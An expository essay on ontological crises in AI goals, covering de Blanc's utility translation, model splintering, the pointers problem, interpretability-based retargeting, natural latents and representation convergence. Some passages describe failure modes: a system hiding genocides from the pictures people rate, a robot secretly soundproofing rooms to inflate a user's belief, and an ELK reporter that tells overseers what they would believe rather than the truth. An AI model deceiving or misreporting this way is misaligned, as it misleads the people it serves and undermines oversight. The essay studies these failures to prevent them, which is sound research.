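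Arbital describes an agent, AIXI-atomic, whose designers know its representation exactly. Like AIXI, it weighs possible universes by their simplicity and their fit with its experience, but considers only universes of classical atoms. Each atom is a token with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

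In our universe, this agent would see the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. It couldn't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow that. The simplest atomic universe that fits the evidence would contain an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and it isn't clear what it would do in our universe.

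Letting the agent believe in nuclear physics does not help if its utility function gives the same number *c* to every universe without basic carbon atoms. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

$$EU(a)=P(\text{nuclear})\,c+P(\text{atomic})\,\mathbb{E}[\text{diamond}\mid a,\text{atomic}]$$

If the agent's actions don't affect which physics is true, the nuclear physics term in its expected utility is the same for every action. Its choices then depend only on what would happen if classical atoms were real, even if it gives that possibility a probability of one in a billion. It therefore behaves just like an agent that has ruled out nuclear physics.

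Most people would expect a sensible diamond maximizer to conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons, and to keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* but gives no formula for it.

### A translation that preserves predictions

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a rule for a simple class of models. The agent has an old ontology, *O*<sub>0</sub>, for which its programmers wrote a utility function, and a new one, *O*<sub>1</sub>, which it now considers more accurate. Each is a *finite state model*, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. A table *T*<sup>x</sup> gives the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action *x*, and a table *A* gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The two models can have different states, but they share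 the same actions and sensor readings, which can be used to compare them.

The translation φ runs from the new model to the old one. For each new state *j*, it gives the probability φ<sub>ij</sub> that *j* corresponds to the old state *i*. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

$$U'(j)=\sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U(i)$$

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, whatever names the programmers gave the states. If the two models have the same structure, φ should pair their states one to one, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should come close to doing so. The method therefore also looks for a map back from old to new, written φ<sup>−1</sup> although it need not be a true inverse, and requires each model to simulate the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one can translate the current state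 into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the answer back. A good pair of maps makes such detours as accurate as possible. It minimises

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

*D* is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, added up over all states. It is 0 if the detour gives exactly the right probabilities, and it grows as the detour gives lower probabilities to what the model itself predicts. (The paper's displayed formula has an extra map in both sensor terms, which does not fit the sizes of the tables. This version follows the paper's explanation.)

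In the worked example, the agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program that started from random maps and improved them step by step found several solutions in ten runs, and the best was this:

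| New square | Corresponding old square | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probabilities of about ½ each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The translation is not exact, because the old model has only four squares and the new one has five. A step right from new square 3 always reaches square 4, but translating that step through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only 36%, and gives the right end 50%. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of the old squares, each of which returns to itself at least 85% of the time, but the middle square of the new corridor does so only 28% of the time.

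De Blanc wrote the paper to start a discussion and acknowledges the method's limits. The method is ad hoc, covers only finite models, and takes too much computation for large ones. It does not cover agents that get new sensors or limbs, models whose time steps differ in length, or continuous models. It also separates an agent's uncertainty about which model is right from its uncertainty about the state of the world, a distinction de Blanc might want to remove.

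The formula also implies that the method can carry over a goal about hidden things only if those things make some difference to what the agent could observe. Suppose that in the old model a sealed box contains either a diamond or a piece of glass, and nothing the agent does will ever reveal which. Swapping these two states leaves all the tables the same, so for any best translation there is an equally good one that swaps the diamond and the glass.

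An agent whose utility depends only on its sensor readings would avoid the problems caused by a change in ontology, but de Blanc rejects that solution because such an agent might tamper with its sensors.

### When the new ontology only adds detail

In the ideal case, the new ontology refines the old one. It only splits old states into more specific ones, so every new state belongs to exactly one old state. For example, a simple theory of gases describes a bottle by its volume, pressure and temperature, and a better theory adds which gas the bottle contains. "A litre of gas" then covers both a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen, and every statement in the old theory has an exact translation into the new one.

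Let *q*(*s*) be the old state to which the new state *s* belongs, and let the new utility of *s* be *U*(*q*(*s*)). If the two models agree on the probability of every old state, then

$$\sum_s P'(s\mid a)\,U(q(s))=\sum_x P(x\mid a)\,U(x)$$

because adding up the new states within each old state *x* gives back *P*(*x* | *a*). Every action keeps its expected utility, so the best action remains the best. *Extension & Universality* recommends this as a test for changes of ontology in general, while admitting that the idea still needs a precise statement. It compares the agent to a statistical model that predicts exam scores and aims for the smallest sum of squared errors. Adding a variable that reduces the errors is an improvement by the model's own standard. Changing what counts as an error might not be.

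Even an exact translation may not give the agent what it wants. Colthurst (2013), in a critique of de Blanc's method, imagines a robot that thinks the world is a line with ten positions, from 0 to 9, and wants to be as far along it as possible. It then finds that the line has a hundred positions, ten within each old one. The translated utility function gives positions 10 to 19 the same value and then jumps at position 20, so the robot has no reason to move from 10 to 19. We would expect it to prefer a utility function that rises steadily with each position.

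A commenter replied that φ gives probabilities, so it could change gradually and smooth out the steps. This helps when a new state could correspond to more than one old state, as with the middle square of the corridor, but not when every new position clearly lies within one old position.

Colthurst suggests choosing the most plausible new utility function among those whose average over each group of new positions equals the old value. The steadily rising function *x*/10 − 0.45 meets this condition, but so does the staircase. To prefer the slope, the robot needs *meta-preferences*, Colthurst's term for preferences about utility functions. These might include a preference for functions that are smooth, symmetrical or easy to compute. The robot might also need meta-preferences about how to treat things it didn't know existed. If it avoids risks with one resource and then discovers another, its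 old utility function doesn't determine whether it should avoid risks with the new one too. Colthurst thinks there is no right answer to this in advance, and that designers have to supply the meta-preferences along with the original goal.

New detail in an agent's ontology can also raise questions that people would recognise as moral. Once a diamond maximizer knows about neutrons, it can distinguish ordinary carbon from carbon-14, which forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons. Arbital compares deciding whether carbon-14 counts towards diamond to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. People learned to value one another as whole persons, then found that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees share. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities would decide, perhaps without anyone noticing, whether chimpanzees are persons.

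### When no translation is exact

Some new theories do more than add detail to the old one. In Newton's physics, an object's mass does not depend on its speed, and the mass of a group of objects is the sum of their masses. Relativity has no single quantity with both properties. An object's *rest mass* is independent of its speed, but the rest mass of a group can be greater than the sum of its members' rest masses. An object's energy divided by the square of the speed of light does add up across a group, but it increases with the object's speed.

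Suppose a robot wants to gather as much mass as possible and has two one-kilogram balls moving in opposite directions, each at 60% of the speed of light. Their rest masses add up to 2 kg, but their total energy is equivalent to 2.5 kg. The robot has a reason to accelerate everything it owns if its goal is total energy, but not if its goal is the sum of rest masses. For a one-kilogram object moving at motorway speed, the two quantities differ by only about five trillionths of a gram, so the robot's behaviour before it learned relativity would not show which one it should pursue.

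A concept can also turn out to refer to nothing. An agent might want to save as many souls as possible and then conclude that there are none. If its utility function is zero for any world without souls, all its actions have the same expected utility in such worlds. If the agent still sees a one-in-a-million chance that souls exist, it will choose its actions as if they do, as with the diamond maximizer that cared only about basic carbon.

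De Blanc's method would still give this agent a new utility function, because it assigns every new state to some mixture of old ones. A living person behaves much as the old model expected a person with a soul to behave, so the method would probably transfer the value of souls to living people. That may be a good answer, but the method would transfer value in this way for any concept, however badly mistaken. Designers could detect a poor match only by checking how much error remained.

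*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that people have treated a range of problems as one. Some come from changes in the level of detail. These include simple reductions and *multiple realizability*, where different lower-level things can make up the same higher-level thing. They also include *incommensurability*, where the old and new descriptions have no common measure, and Newtonian mass seems closest to this. Other problems come from changes in the physical or social context. For instance, a government can make a banknote-collecting robot's goal fail just by issuing new notes, without any change in the robot's physics.

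### Which translation distorts least

If no translation is exact, the agent might choose the one that distorts its goal least, but it then needs a way to measure distortion. De Blanc's formula is one such measure. It gives errors about movement the same weight as errors about sensor readings, and it counts errors about every state equally, however rarely the agent visits that state. Other weights could favour a different translation. The choice of weights matters only when no exact translation exists, because an exact translation has no error under any weights.

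Perhaps we could make this choice impartially by following a general procedure, just as people with different values can use the same statistical rules to learn from the same evidence. De Blanc's measure seems to be this kind of procedure, since it depends only on how well each model predicts the other.

The translation that best preserves predictions may not preserve what the programmers wanted. Suppose they had given the third of the corridor's four squares a utility of 1 and the others 0. They might have wanted the agent to stand on the third square from the left, or one step from the right end. In a corridor of four squares, these are the same place, so both wishes lead to the same utility function. In a corridor of five, they are squares 3 and 4. The translation in the table, the best available at preserving predictions, gives square 4 a utility of 1 and square 3 a utility of about 0.5.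 This suits programmers who wanted the agent near the right end, but gives a poor result for those who wanted it on the third square.

How well one model simulates another is a matter of fact, but whether an agent should translate its goal in the way that best preserves predictions is a judgement. Designers could give more weight to errors about whatever the agent cares about, but they would then need to know what it cares about before they could work out what its goal becomes. Any reasonable measure would still exclude some translations, such as one that sends the agent in the original example to the left end of the corridor. A general procedure might therefore rule out most translations and leave designers to choose among the rest. Some people who have worked on the problem suspect that any translation will be unnatural in places, and they use this to argue against the orthogonality thesis.

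### Rescuing what the old concept referred to

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that if *X* turns out to consist of *Y*, then by default *Y* should take over the role of *X* in the agent's utility function. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and scientists then discovered that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this approach, people would conclude that warmth had been particle motion all along and value that motion exactly as they had valued warmth, so they would still prefer a warm summer to a cold winter. Someone might instead despair because there is "really" no heat, only particles without any temperature.

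Arbital presents this as a recommendation, because consistency alone does not require it. An agent that stops caring about warmth is consistent, and so is an agent that cares about particle motion. Neither has any reason to become like the other. The argument is for people who feel drawn to both reactions and have not settled on either. They can imagine having always known what heat is, and ask whether they would then have found any reason to despair.

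A goal is harder to rescue if the old concept covered several things. Someone who valued "warmth" in both fireplaces and chilli peppers would learn that the two kinds of warmth have little in common physically, and might then value both or decide that only one had ever mattered.

A different difficulty arises when a goal depends on a false theory. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called *caloric*. If someone had come to believe that this fluid was what made warmth good, Arbital proposes that they go back to the feeling about warmth that led to the theory and attach it to the true explanation. Looking for whatever in modern physics most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity, would be absurd. Similarly, someone who defined goodness as whatever God commands and then stopped believing in God could return to the moral feelings they had before adopting that definition.

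It isn't clear how far back to go. Many convictions that people now hold dear, such as that everyone has equal rights, may come partly from beliefs they no longer hold, such as that God created all souls equal. Arbital leaves open whether to keep such convictions, and suggests that the answer may depend on the results of each policy.

When their theories change, people can go back to the feelings behind their values. A diamond maximizer whose only goal is a formula about type-6 atoms has only the formula. It is also not confused about what it wants, so the argument for rescuing its goal would not persuade it. Designers would have to build the rescue in beforehand, for instance by matching a description of diamond to the agent's world model, as in Hibbard's design, and repeating the match after every change. The description would have to use terms that survive the changes, such as "things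 with bonds to four similar things in a tetrahedral pattern". Arbital's analysis of heat is therefore good advice for people about their own values, but for an artificial agent it mostly describes the result that designers want.

### Watching for a goal that splinters

Stuart Armstrong has studied how an agent moves from one imperfect model to another, without assuming that it will ever have a perfect one. *"Generalised" models* uses physics as an example, which moved from Aristotle's elements to Newton's forces, then to curved space-time and quantum states. *Model splintering* occurs when such a change leaves an old concept, or a goal that depends on it, without a clear meaning.

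Suppose a sorting robot earns a reward for each red object it finds. Every object in its factory is either a smooth, red cube that stays dark at night or a furry, blue egg that glows. The robot then learns to perceive surface, shape and glow as well as colour. Its new reward function could be any weighted count

$$R'=\alpha N_{\text{red}}+\beta N_{\text{smooth}}+\gamma N_{\text{cube}}+\delta N_{\text{dark}},\qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma+\delta=1$$

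where each *N* is the number of objects with that property. In this factory, all these functions agree perfectly with the old one, since each cube adds 1 and each egg adds 0. But one of Armstrong's slides has a red, dark, furry egg. It would add α + δ, which could be 0, 1 or anything in between. The old goal has splintered, because several natural versions of it now disagree.

The robot can notice the disagreement without knowing which version is right, and it can then act cautiously or ask someone. It should compare each new model with the one it had in training, because a chain of small translations can hide the problem. Suppose the robot can still see only colour when it moves to a warehouse where some cubes are blue. It will keep counting red objects, and when it later learns about shapes, its goal will seem clear. If it had learned about shapes in the factory, it would have realised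 that its training never distinguished red objects from cubes.

The method depends on deciding which versions of a goal are "natural". "Count red objects, except the one in the display case" also agrees with everything the robot has seen, and if contrived versions like this were allowed, every goal would splinter constantly. Yet a factory manager may want that exception. Deciding what is natural therefore raises the same difficulty as choosing a measure of distortion, although the robot only has to decide about the objects it meets, and it can get help.

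Arbital points out that asking the programmers for help is complicated, because a new ontology may leave the agent unsure what a programmer is, just as an instruction agent may be unsure who counts as its user. A commenter on the page replied that an agent would learn what "programmer" means from experience, and could use the same ability to work out what programmers are under a new physics. The commenter thought that the whole problem arises from the diamond example, which tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and point to diamond in it, and that this strategy was never going to work. The reply is good for ordinary cases, since evidence about how people use a word is also evidence about what it refers to. Such evidence helps less with carbon-14, because the programmers may never have thought about it, and asking them would then show only that they hadn't decided.

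### How people cope

Physics students learn that solid objects are mostly empty space, that particles have no definite position until someone measures them, and that, on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the world has a vast number of branching histories. The students still like the same music and want the same things for dinner. This suggests that a goal can survive a large change of ontology without any special effort to preserve it.

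By contrast, a person who stops believing in an all-powerful, perfectly good creator may give up prayer, leave a community and change their mind about what their life is for, though some of their aims survive.

The difference comes from whether the concepts behind a goal still apply, not from how much the fundamental theory changes. Quantum mechanics gives almost the same predictions as older physics for tables, music and dinner, so every concept that a student's tastes depend on still applies, but no part of an atheist's world model takes over the role of God. Students also add the new ontology without replacing the old one, and go on using their everyday concepts to choose what to eat. Artificial agents might do the same, with a world model that has several levels, so that they think about wings when they design an aeroplane and about atoms when they do chemistry. A goal about wings could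 then stay at its own level. Arbital knew of no worked-out theory of probability for such models, and an agent would still need a rule for cases in which the levels disagree.

Social change can have the same effect as a new theory. Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. While Yugoslavia existed, this person could be loyal to Croatia, to communism and to Yugoslavia without ranking them. Then the country broke up, and no single course of action served all three. The person's values in 1985 may not have determined which loyalty would take priority.

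## Stating a goal by pointing at a concept inside the agent

Designers who want a diamond maximiser may not need to define diamond. A capable agent will probably learn to recognise diamonds because the concept helps it predict the world. The designers could then tell the agent to maximise whatever that concept represents in its world model. People do something similar when they point at a ring and ask for more of that metal without knowing what gold is. The goal would improve as the agent's concept improved. But the designers would have to find the concept inside the agent, and it would have to be the one they had in mind.

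### The pointers problem

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) explains why such a match is hard even to define. People mostly care about latent variables, which they infer from what they see and hear. A woman who wants her brother to be happy has to infer his happiness from his face, and his smile may be forced. She may also want strangers she will never meet or affect to be happy, although nothing she does could reveal that wish.

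Someone who wants her brother to be happy isn't satisfied with just believing that he is. An AI system that ignores this difference could go badly wrong. Suppose it asks people to rank possible worlds by looking at pictures from each. They will give a low rank to a world where a genocide is in the news, but they won't notice a genocide that the pictures don't show, so the system may learn to keep genocides out of the news. To avoid this, it has to optimise the latent variables people care about, such as the brother's happiness. But these variables belong to people's world models and may correspond to nothing outside them. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy, even though ghosts don't exist.

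The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the environment, or in another agent's world model, correspond to an agent's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. When two mining robots described the same routes by different features, a reversible transformation converted one robot's goal into the other's. There may be no such transformation between a person and an AI system. The system may predict wrongly if it plans with the person's world model, but its own model may lack the variables that the person's utility function takes as inputs. Asking people to rank the system's possible actions does not solve this, because their world models may not include some of those actions, just as no one's world model in the Middle Ages included genetic engineering.

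*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) points out that people use the name "pointers problem" for several related problems. Even if a counterpart exists, designers still have to make the system aim at it and not at something similar. If none exists, they need a rule for what to do instead, and the right rule may depend on the person. Someone who stops believing in ghosts might transfer their concern for ghosts to living people, while someone else might drop it.

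### Two models of a noisy house

Alice and Bob live in an old house with two bedrooms, each of which is either quiet or noisy at night. Alice thinks a ghost causes the noise. In her model, the ghost is content on half of all nights, and each bedroom is quiet with probability 0.9 on those nights. When the ghost is upset, each bedroom is quiet with probability 0.1. Bob thinks the pipes cause the noise. In his model, the first bedroom is quiet on half of all nights, and the second matches it with probability 0.82.

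| Night | Alice's model | Bob's model |
|---|---|---|
| Both quiet | ½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 0.41 | ½ × 0.82 = 0.41 |
| Both noisy | ½ × 0.1² + ½ × 0.9² = 0.41 | ½ × 0.82 = 0.41 |
| Only the first quiet | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | ½ × 0.18 = 0.09 |
| Only the second quiet | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | ½ × 0.18 = 0.09 |

The models give the same probability to everything that Alice and Bob can hear, so listening will never show which model is right. Alice wants the ghost to be content. A household robot that uses Bob's model has no variable for the ghost's mood, but it can calculate what Alice would believe. She will be 99% sure that the ghost is content if both bedrooms are quiet, and 50% sure if only one is.

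A robot that maximised this estimate would soundproof the bedrooms without telling Alice, which, according to her own model, would not help the ghost. A robot could instead decide that her goal is void, or that she really wants a quiet house. Both models make the same predictions, so the predictions give no reason to prefer any of these answers.

### Retargeting a search

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes. With good enough tools, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) argues, designers could set an AI system's goal directly, without relying on training to instil it. Wentworth calls the method "Just Retarget the Search", and it rests on two assumptions:

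- The system contains a general search process, which accepts many different targets and returns plans for reaching them, much as a navigation program accepts any destination.
- The system has an internal concept for the target that the designers want, such as what the user intends.

The designers would then take three steps:

1. Find the system's internal representation of the wanted target.
2. Find the search process and the place where it reads its target.
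3. Write the representation into that place.

Developers who point at a concept inside the system would never have to define the target in physical terms. Wentworth expects that they would usually have to compose the target from the system's concepts, since the system might not have a single concept for it, and guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". They would probably also have to point the system's search at the target repeatedly during training, so that a partly formed search did not pursue something else.

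Researchers did something similar on a small scale when they steered the maze-solving mouse by changing its activations, although the only goal they could set was a location.

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, critics mainly doubt that capable systems will contain a general search process. No system can consider every plan, so it needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, to pick out the promising ones. If those heuristics are suited to one goal, giving the system a new target will not change them. For example, the chess program Stockfish has heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win, and these would be of little use if its goal were changed to maximising its number of pawns.

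Wentworth replies that many heuristics depend on the environment and very little on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps a driver find a route between almost any two towns. People can also switch between very different goals. One of Wentworth's acquaintances has had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad in time for Christmas.

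A search process also generates subgoals, such as reaching Sacramento on the way from Los Angeles to Seattle. Designers should therefore replace only the overall goal and let the system choose the subgoals. One critic accepted that a trained system could have this structure but expected real systems to rely more on specialised skills than on search.

If that is right, a retargeted system may be much less capable at its new goal than at its old one. This would matter most if it had to compete with systems that still had their original goals. The method also needs very good interpretability tools. A weaker tool that showed only that a system was thinking about pathogens could still warn an overseer, but the overseer could not use it to change the system's goal.

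Wentworth would not want to rely on this method for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The target might also lose its meaning if the system handled a change of ontology badly.

### Finding a person in the world model

*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes a system whose designers write the search themselves, so they don't have to find one in a trained network. The system's network learns a world model only by predicting observations. A program then looks in this model for the *operator*, the person the system is meant to serve, and estimates that person's policy. Another program infers a utility function from the policy, and the search looks for actions that score highly on that function.

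The inference favours utility functions that are simple and that make the operator look competent. It measures competence by how rarely a random policy π′ would do at least as well as the operator's policy π:

$$P(U\mid\pi)\;\propto\;\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'}\big[\mathbb{E}\,U(\pi')\ge\mathbb{E}\,U(\pi)\big]}$$

Here *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for *U*. Suppose one random policy in a thousand does as well as the operator at making money, and one in ten does as well at making friends. The money hypothesis then gets 100 times as much weight for competence. But if its shortest program is 7 bits longer than the friends hypothesis's, its weight is divided by 2<sup>7</sup> = 128, which leaves the friends hypothesis with slightly more weight.

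The rule is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann think any such method needs. It counts heavily against the reversed reward function, since almost every random policy would do better than the operator by that standard. The proposal also suggests lowering the score again when the operator looks nearly perfect, which would count against a utility function that rewards exactly what the operator does.

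The pointers problem arises again when the program has to locate the operator. It is unclear, even in principle, how to identify a person's policy among the computations of a neural network. The program would also have to exclude chess programs, evolution and even thermometers, which may look like competent agents with simple goals. The inferred utility function also takes the world model's latent variables as input. If the model's ontology is very different from ours, the simplest function that fits the operator's policy may be unrecognisable to humans.

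All three researchers behind the proposal later became more worried that its learned components would develop goals of their own. Two of them also concluded that the key difficulty was finding agents in the world model.

### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could learn what an AI system knows when its ontology differs from theirs. They imagine a vault that contains a diamond, a camera and machinery for stopping thieves. An AI system called the *predictor* predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions by the machinery, and a search picks actions whose predicted video looks good.

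Suppose a thief takes the diamond and fixes a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video looks the same as if the diamond were still there. But the predictor may represent the theft in its activations, because it has to model what happens in the vault to predict what the camera will show.

People could train another network, the *reporter*, to read these activations and answer "Is the diamond in the vault?", using cases in which they knew the answer. The reporter could become a *direct translator*, which finds and reports the predictor's information about the diamond, or a *human simulator*, which works out and reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both would get every training case right, and they would give different answers only when people were mistaken. The robot that calculated Alice's beliefs about the ghost was a human simulator.

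Preferring simple reporters may make the problem worse. The translation may have to get longer as the predictor's ontology differs more from ours, while a simulation of a person need not, so the human simulator might be the simpler reporter for an advanced predictor.

#### Whether anyone can guarantee the translation

Suppose someone finds an automatic method that trains a reporter on correct answers to easy cases. The method guarantees that the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones. People can then add that case to the easy ones and apply the method again. If they keep repeating this and the guarantees hold every time, the reporter will eventually answer "yes" in every case where that is correct, even though people gave it answers only to simple questions of fact.

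This seems unlikely to work in general, because some cases depend on what people value. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its exact mirror image. The dog's organs all work, but it will starve because its body can't use food made by other living things. A mirror-image diamond, though, is as good as the original. A dog owner who knew nothing about the handedness of molecules could not provide examples that distinguish the two cases. Extending the concept "healthy" correctly to the mirror-image dog would require information about what we value in dogs, and it is hard to see how the owner's answers could supply it.

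The argument does not prove impossibility, and a good reply is that the method need not settle every case. The reporter could answer "unclear" for the mirror-image dog, and the search could choose only plans that get a clear "yes". This might be enough for the vault, since people know what it means for the diamond to be there but can't see whether it is. But the reporter would still have to recognise unclear cases. Mirroring a dog is fatal although moving or turning it is harmless, and telling these changes apart already requires some knowledge of what people want from a dog.

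### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one agent's latent variable has a counterpart in another's model, whatever latent variables the other agent uses. Their theorem concerns two agents who agree on the probabilities of two observations, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Each agent's latent variable must explain the whole connection between the observations, so that they are independent once its value is known. This condition is *mediation*. *Redundancy* requires in addition that each observation alone reveals the value. For a latent variable Λ, the two conditions are

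$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable Bob uses that satisfies mediation. This is because each observation reveals the value of Alice's variable, and Bob's variable must contain any information the two observations share. If Alice's variable is not a natural latent, at least one of the observations does not reveal its value, and Bob can prevent the translation by using that observation as his latent variable. He did this in the noisy house, where his model starts from the noise in the first bedroom, which does not determine the ghost's mood.

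The theorem also has an approximate version, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bedroom's noise leaves Alice with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the ghost's mood, and the theorem guarantees only that Bob's variable leaves no more than twice that, 0.94 bits. This guarantee is almost useless, because a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty.

Now suppose the ghost's mood lasts all night, and Alice and Bob listen for nine hours in each bedroom. Given the mood, each hour is quiet or noisy independently, with the same probabilities as before. Nine hours in one bedroom leave only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the mood, so Bob's variable can leave no more than about 0.01. To match Alice's predictions, Bob needs a variable that stays the same all night, such as whether the pressure in the pipes is high or low. Low pressure then corresponds to a content ghost.

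The translation now exists, but it does not give Alice what she wanted. She cared about a being with feelings, and its counterpart in Bob's model is water pressure. The theorem guarantees only that Bob's variable contains the information in Alice's. It does not settle whether someone who valued one should value the other. People who valued warmth faced the same question when they learned that it was the motion of particles.

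Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas as an example of an approximate natural latent, since anyone can measure it in one part of the container, and distant parts are nearly independent once it is known. The bias of a die is another example, since either half of a thousand rolls reveals it. They also expect, from an informal argument, that systems with limited capacity will tend to represent natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that explain the connection between the observations. They point out that some observations have no natural latent. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes this line of work for having too few precisely worked examples of different kinds of concept.

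### Tests for shared concepts in neural networks

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. They found that the better a language model was, the more its representations of captions resembled vision models' representations of the matching pictures. In 2025, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla looked for similar effects in comparisons with biological vision.

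Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size can inflate such results. Some measures give higher similarity scores to networks with more activations per layer, even when the networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions many times and measuring how much similarity remained.

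Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 pictures with captions. One measure, *centered kernel alignment*, depends on how similar all the items are to one another in each model. Its scores correlated with the language models' ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. Another measure compares each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. If three of the ten match, the score is 0.3, while chance would give about 0.01. This measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

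In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026) dispute part of this conclusion. They point out that the two kinds of measure differ in more than scale, since the neighbour measure ignores distances while the global measures depend on numerical similarities. They therefore connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counted how many links two models shared. This agreement also tended to rise with the models' capacity, so convergence is not limited to small neighbourhoods. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, agreement fell and the trend flattened.

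These results are encouraging for finding familiar concepts in a network, since networks that group the same things together probably have similar concepts for them. They give less reason to think a whole utility function can be stated this way, because it must also specify how much better one outcome is than another. Some of the agreement may come from the training data, since the models learned from pictures and text that people had made or chosen.

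### Values and concepts that people lack

Different agents can easily agree on what a tree is. *The Pointers Problem* notes that an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one, so even an alien would have a reason to notice the pattern. An agent with a poor concept of trees would make poor predictions about them.

Predictions do much less to correct a concept of what is good. An agent that deals with people has to predict what they will praise and condemn, so it has a reason to learn what they approve of. If their approval is mistaken, it still explains what they say and do. Designers who look for the variable that best fits people's judgements may therefore find approval instead of goodness, just as they may get a human simulator when they want a translator.

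The agent may also have the right concept, but in a form that designers can't safely use. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) warns that networks' concepts for what people care about could be very fuzzy, even if people and networks share many concepts. A powerful search could then choose an outcome that scores highly only because the concept has no clear boundary there.

The natural latents theorem does not limit what a superintelligence might represent beyond our concepts. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variable determines it, but Bob's may also contain much that Alice's does not. A superintelligence in Bob's position could have a counterpart for every natural latent in human thought and still use many concepts that no person has.

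People could give a superintelligence a goal in terms of the concepts they share with it, but it might achieve that goal in ways whose importance they could not see, like a surgeon who returns a mirror-image dog to an owner who asked only for a healthy one. If the superintelligence already had a goal in terms of concepts people do not share, they might be able to point to the corresponding variable in its world model but not say what the variable meant.

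### Preferences over events

The pointers problem is especially hard if a utility function has to take a complete description of the world as its input, since no agent has such a description. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues that a rational agent can have preferences over events it is able to consider, such as "there is a diamond in this box", without assigning a utility to every complete world. Demski draws on the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, in which each proposition has a probability and a desirability.

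Suppose an agent gives a diamond in the box a desirability of 10, then learns that carbon atoms can have extra neutrons. It can now divide the event into "an ordinary diamond" and "a carbon-14 diamond". If it thinks a diamond in the box has a 90% chance of being ordinary and a 10% chance of being carbon-14, the weighted average of the two desirabilities must be 10. Values of 10 and 10 would work, and so would 11 and 1, since 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. The agent can keep its old preference while it works out the new ones, but the framework does not determine how desirable a carbon-14 diamond should be.

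Some goals are also easier to state over events than over complete histories. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button at some point, in a world that goes on forever. A utility function over complete histories would be 1 if anyone ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. A program that reads the history day by day could never return 0, because someone might still press the button tomorrow. But the agent can easily prefer "someone presses the button today" to "nobody ever presses it", and estimate how likely each event is.

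Defenders of utility over worlds can reply that a complete world is just a very long, consistent list of events, so anyone who has the events can construct the worlds. This is mathematically true, but each complete world may have probability zero, and Jeffrey's framework assigns no desirability to an event with probability zero. The agent's preferences would then come from events it can describe only in part, and a function over worlds would add nothing it could use.

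On this view, an agent's goal is defined in the agent's own terms from the start. Alice can prefer that the ghost be content without saying what ghosts consist of. If she stops believing in ghosts, she will consider that event very unlikely, and her preferences among other events can still guide her. But the household robot does not have her concept of a ghost, so it has to work out which events in its own world model, if any, to bring about on her behalf.

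## Whether intelligence and final goals can vary independently

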